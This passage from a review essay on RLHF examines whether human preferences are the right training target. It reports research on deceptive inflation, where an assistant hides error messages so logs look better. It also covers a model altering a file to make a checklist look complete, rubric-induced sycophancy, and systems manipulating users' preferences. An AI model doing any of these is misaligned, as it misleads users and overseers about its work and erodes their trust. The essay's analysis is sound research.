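- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but at a cost that makes it truly worse.

Suppose an assistant tries to install some software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. The assistant can also hide error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −5 because the user doesn't know anything went wrong. An attempt that leaves errors visible is worth 1 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.5.

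After a hidden failure the log is blank, as it would be if the assistant hadn't tried. If the evaluator thinks a blank log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, the log looks worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. An attempt with hidden errors then appears to be worth 2.75 on average, well above the honest attempt, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. With these numbers, the honest attempt looks better only if the evaluator puts the chance of a concealed failure above 80%.

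Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose another installation always works and is worth 6 to the user, but leaves no message. The assistant can print a long log to prove that it worked, but having to read the log reduces the value to 5. If the evaluator sees no message and believes there is a 10% chance that the installation worked and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, the quiet installation looks worth 0.6 and the noisy one 5. Training then favours the noisy one, even though the quiet one is better for the user.

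Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever standard RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

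### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If a developer knew what the evaluator believed the agent had done, the training method could credit each judgment to that believed behaviour. A good rating for the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball, which is what the evaluator thought she saw. Dandekar and colleagues' model, described earlier, instead used beliefs about what an agent could do next.

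Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for evaluators' beliefs on four versions of the software examples. The evaluators were simulated, and the learner knew their beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF failed in all four versions. Accounting for the beliefs produced the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't fully determined the reward.

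Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can leave the rewards ambiguous. In the first example, the evaluator's choices imply that they value a blank log at −0.5. That fits a reward of −5 for a concealed failure and 0 for not trying, but it also fits rewards of 4 and −1, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5. A system using the second pair of rewards would hide its errors whenever an attempt failed, because it would value a concealed failure at 4 and a visible one at −4. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

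People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. An evaluator has a reward for each feature, such as "the ball is grasped", and an impression of how strongly each feature is present. Her judgment is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the strength she believes its feature has. To recover her values from her judgments, a developer needs to know which features she uses and what each video or log leads her to believe about them. The belief model must also be complete, which holds when those beliefs vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. If no video makes her think that the hand is merely in front of the ball, the developer can't learn from her ratings how she values that outcome.

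Nobody has a list of an evaluator's features, so the researchers suggest that a developer could instead use a richer belief model, one that can represent every set of values and judgments consistent with the true model. They call this *covering* the true model, and prove that a complete covering model can replace it. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, hoping that a linear transformation would recover the features people use. The proposal is still theoretical, and meeting one requirement probably makes the other harder to meet. A richer set of features is more likely to include the evaluator's, but it also takes more varied evidence to determine the reward for each feature.

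### How far training still relies on human comparisons

Developers' documents show that human judgments remain one of several sources of reward, but not how much weight those judgments carry. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it combined rewards for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and whether they followed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, reported that Claude 2's reward model used human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models.

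Developers still spend substantial sums on human comparisons. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, and notes that professional workforces produce data for the most popular models. Many teams new to RLHF avoid this expense by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Developers also increasingly pay people to write prompts and difficult tasks rather than to compare answers.

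An AI judge that picks the better of two answers replaces the annotator, but the preference model may stay the same. Training a reward model on the judge's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss still assumes that a single score for each answer can explain those choices. Written principles make the intended standard explicit, so the developer no longer has to infer it from annotators' preferences. But someone has to choose the principles and decide how to handle conflicts between them. The judge can also still miss a false claim or favour an answer because of its position in the pair.

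With a rubric, a judge can score each answer directly, so training needs no formula for choices, but it still assumes that a single number can combine the criteria. Some methods also rescale the scores for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to each prompt from the policy, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 5 and 9 then have the same effect on training as scores of 6.9, 7 and 7.1, so a trivial difference on one prompt can count as much as a large one on another.

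Rubrics can also introduce sycophancy without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used GRPO to train a small Llama model, which agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when the rubrics emphasised these values and in 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and another 20 picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that rubrics can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do in practice.

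Tasks that a program can check depend least on a theory of human preference. The program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. Developers sometimes turn these checks into preference pairs, with a correct answer chosen and an incorrect one rejected. If they then train with DPO, they are again relying on the Bradley–Terry model, which tends to push reward gaps towards infinity when one kind of answer always wins.

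The check also has to cover what matters. Lang and Forré describe an experiment in which a language model altered a file so that a checklist looked complete to a simulated evaluator. This is the blank-log problem without a human evaluator. Many tasks are also only partly checkable. In Lambert's example, a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters, but choosing between two poems that both pass still requires a person's taste or a model trained to predict it.

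## Arguments about whether preferences are the right target

Suppose a developer had a perfect preference model, which predicted every choice an annotator would make. Some researchers think it would still be a mistake to build AI systems that aim to satisfy the preferences behind those choices. The broadest case comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise four commitments, and think that most alignment methods rely on at least two of them:

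- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rationality consists in maximising expected utility, so researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

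Much of their case against the first commitment rests on systematic errors and constructed preferences, which earlier sections covered. They add that a preference conveys very little information. People choose by applying concepts such as honesty or kindness, which both describe a thing and evaluate it, and a ranking doesn't record these concepts. One annotator may like the apologetic email to the professor for its honesty and another for its politeness. They would give it the same label but disagree about a polite lie. Asking annotators for their reasons may not solve this, because Wu's participants readily gave reasons for answers they had rejected.

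Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the Boltzmann model with the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would rule out the man who hates the stairs but always takes them, and they think it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but behaviour alone can't confirm the assumption.

### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

The utility theorem describes people who meet its four conditions, but it doesn't show that a rational person has to meet them. The usual argument that rationality requires them is that anyone who violates them is exposed to a sure loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) begins with someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She has A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small fee to trade B for A. She ends up with A again, but with less money. Gustafsson argues that similar schemes can be used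 to defend all four conditions.

Completeness, the condition that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, is the most disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Suppose she has three options:

- **Stay** in the democratic country.
- **Leave** for the secure one.
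- **Stay poorer**, which is the same as staying but with £1,000 less.

Suppose a person prefers the option Stay to the option Stay poorer, but can't rank a third option, Leave, against either of them. She isn't indifferent between Leave and Stay, because then she would prefer Leave to Stay poorer. No utility function can represent her preferences, because any number assigned to Leave would rank it above or below at least one of the other two.

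A trader could try to exploit her by offering to swap Stay for Leave, and then Leave for Stay with £1,000 less. She has no preference against either swap, but if she accepts both, she loses £1,000.

But her preferences don't force her to accept, whereas the person with cyclic preferences wants every trade. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the loss depends on an assumption about how she chooses. She can follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. After she gives up Stay for Leave, she refuses Stay poorer and keeps Leave. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she has none between Leave and Stay poorer. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a formal choice rule for the same purpose.

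The disagreement is about whether the past should matter. Gustafsson relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. The woman violates it, since she refuses Stay poorer only because she once had Stay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that because she avoids the loss this way, there is reason to doubt the principle. That seems right as far as money pumps go, because the argument was supposed to show that incompleteness leads to losses, and she avoids the loss with almost no effort by remembering what she gave up.

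A person who can't rank two ways of life looks more decisive than she is if she follows the rule in Petersen's article. A commenter on the article objects that an agent following this rule chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. This objection matters to researchers who hope to make AI systems safer by giving them incomplete preferences, for instance so that a system has no preference about whether someone shuts it down. It matters less for deciding whether the person is irrational for being unable to rank the two.

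A critic of Thornley's article finds completeness quite reasonable and asks for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI system that lacks it. This is a fair challenge to a claim about future AI systems, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

A reward model can also misrepresent incomplete preferences. Suppose the woman compares each pair of options many times and equally often, choosing at random when she can't rank them and picking Stay over Stay poorer 95% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, her even splits between Leave and each of the other options would mean that all three have the same reward, which contradicts the 95%. The best-fitting scores put Leave halfway between the other two, 0.66 from each. The reward model therefore predicts that she will choose Stay over Leave 66% of the time, and a policy trained on it would nudge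 her to stay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to avoid this kind of nudge when a person hasn't formed a preference.

They also argue that utility theory would rule out too little even if its conditions were binding. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, fits some utility function. The theory also doesn't separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so someone who consistently wants to hurt people can meet all four conditions.

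### Preferences that the system can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI assistant should satisfy when those preferences change. In a case like the one they use, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The question gets harder if the assistant can influence her preferences. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, after which she would be satisfied with the burgers.

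Their formal model lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one has a reward of 100. Suppose doing nothing has a reward of 0 at the start. If the system adds up Bob's rewards as they occur, converting him gives a higher total than doing nothing once the system has three chances to show him something, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

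This looks like manipulation, but the numbers don't make it so. If we replace the conspiracy theories with opera, which Bob hates at first and then comes to love, the same policy looks like an education. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem sometimes can't determine which influence is acceptable. They compare eight definitions of alignment, and find a cost in each:

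| What the system tries to satisfy | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their final preferences, applied to everything that happened | Ignores what they wanted before the system changed them |
| Their initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in, or make the later person miserable |
| The preferences they would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them |
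| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how those preferences develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Their preferences about the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and one step can be enough to influence someone |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| All the preferences they could come to have, none of which may judge the result worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

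Carroll and colleagues argue that serving a person's initial preferences can leave that person unhappy, though these preferences might seem the safest target because the system gains nothing from a later change of mind. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he would then rate every day of it at −10.

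They compare standard RLHF for chatbots to using final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have influenced them. On this view, sycophancy is a way of changing the annotator. The comparison is useful but loose, because their "state of mind" includes beliefs and emotions, and an annotator who believes a confident falsehood may still value the same things as before.

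The examples are tiny and use numbers chosen to make each definition fail, so they don't show how often the failures would occur in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume the system knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. They reasonably argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even complete knowledge wouldn't determine which preferences should count. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

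Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, but they try to limit how. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values. She should still endorse the outcome at the end. The system shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

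They express the limit on influence as a budget:

sum over time of distance(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under a baseline) ≤ B

Suppose someone's taste for short videos, measured from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.30 without a recommender system but rises to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 over three weeks with one. The distances from the baseline are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which total 0.30, so a budget of 0.25 would rule this out. The formula also penalises small changes that last. A single lasting shift of 0.05 would use up that budget in five weeks, which would be a problem for a tutor whose pupil comes to enjoy reading. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, but a developer would have to justify that choice.

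Requiring later endorsement is a weak safeguard by itself, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion, so the other constraints have to prevent that conversion. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch, without experiments, and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

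### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to changing preferences by proposing that an AI system should aim to follow standards that suit its role, rather than preferences. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending that one is best. It respects the values behind the person's requests and lets them develop, and it refuses to harm other people. Such an assistant would tell the woman thinking of emigrating what each choice involves and leave the decision to her.

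Some argue that RLHF already partly treats annotators' labels as evidence about a standard, rather than as preferences to satisfy. Annotators usually judge how well a response follows instructions or whether it is harmful, which may differ from what they would enjoy reading. This describes crowdworkers following a rubric well, but it fits thumbs-up ratings less well, because those mostly record what users liked.

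Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward when the task is narrow and people are willing to trade one value against another, as when buying groceries. They object to extending it to a person's whole life.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the fourth commitment, to combined preferences. Harsanyi assumed that everyone's preferences, and those of whoever decides for them, meet the conditions of the utility theorem. If the decision-maker also prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that incomplete preferences undermine the first assumption, and that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

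Another argument is that the preferences developers collect may be the wrong ones to add up. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would measure enjoyment but leave out the copyright holders' claims.

They also object to a single powerful system that tries to satisfy all of humanity, arguing that the calculations would be intractable, that no developer would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that it would concentrate too much power. These problems are serious for such a system but have little bearing on a chatbot trained on pooled labels.

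One proposed alternative to targeting preferences is to have the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate the standards it should follow. This approach is called contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that bases moral rules on agreement. In its more demanding form, the standards must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over copying, and the people most exposed to a harm might judge it. People who disagree about what makes a good life may still agree on rules, as drivers do on traffic rules.

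If people cannot agree on the rules a system should follow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could follow rules they would hypothetically accept, or that each group could use its own system if this did little harm to others. The first suggestion brings back much of the original difficulty, because a developer would need to predict what different people would accept, and learning this from their judgments requires a model of how they judge.

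### What researchers have built

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, to represent values with more structure than a ranking has. A person evaluates the options by each concept that matters to her, weighs these evaluations against each other if she can, and then decides. For the woman considering emigration, the first stage would record that leaving is better for security and worse for freedom. The second might produce no ranking, and the system could tell her so.

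Researchers have trained separate reward models for different values and combined their scores using weights that depend on the context. This keeps the values distinct until the scores are combined, but each value is still reduced to a number and traded off against the others.

A 2025 proposal called full-stack alignment uses "thick models of value" that represent norms, roles and obligations. According to Kanwal and Tran, it aims to keep the meaning of values intact across institutions, organisations and technical systems. They object that it describes what this coherence should look like without providing a way to train a system to have it, though their own framework doesn't yet have a training method either.

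Work on explicit standards is further along. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, the "constitution", and developers then train it on the revisions. In collective constitutional AI, a group of people supplies the principles. In moral graph elicitation, people reflect on the values that should guide a chatbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regarded these methods in 2024 as steps towards their proposal, but noted that the methods apply only to language-based assistants and lack a general theory.

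Writing the standards down also doesn't settle whose standards they are. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles.

### The case for comparisons

The practical defence of RLHF starts from Lambert's point that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Halpern and colleagues add that good behaviour depends on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs that are practically impossible to write down. Annotators can recognise a tactful reply even if they can't define tact, so developers can train a model on their choices without a theory of what makes a life go well.

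Models can also learn a lot from relatively few comparisons, as the early work on vivid writing and InstructGPT showed. The philosophical objections are much weaker for tasks like these. If two poems are good in ways that can't be ranked, a user who asked for one poem will probably be happy with either. Getting a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet is also unlikely to change a user's values.

Standards for a role may be harder to apply than they seem. When Alice asks for the burger, a good assistant should respect the values behind her requests, which supports refusing, but it should also respect her autonomy and let her values change, which supports ordering the burger. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine which consideration should take priority. A developer could try to find out by asking people which of several replies to Alice is best, but training on their answers would again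 mean fitting a preference model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept this, since they think preferences are useful evidence about values, but they object to treating that evidence as the goal. A rule, such as a copyright holder's veto, could then override the annotators no matter how many of them prefer the answer it forbids.

The defence is weakest when a system can affect the people who judge it. Favourable ratings helped persuade OpenAI to release the sycophantic GPT-4o, so evidence that people like the results isn't enough to show that comparisons work. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should depend on how much influence a system has. Simple models of preference may be adequate when the influence is small and brief, but systems that remember a person and adapt to her over months need stronger safeguards. The same language model could fall into either group, depending on whether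 someone uses it once to fix a formula or talks to it every evening.
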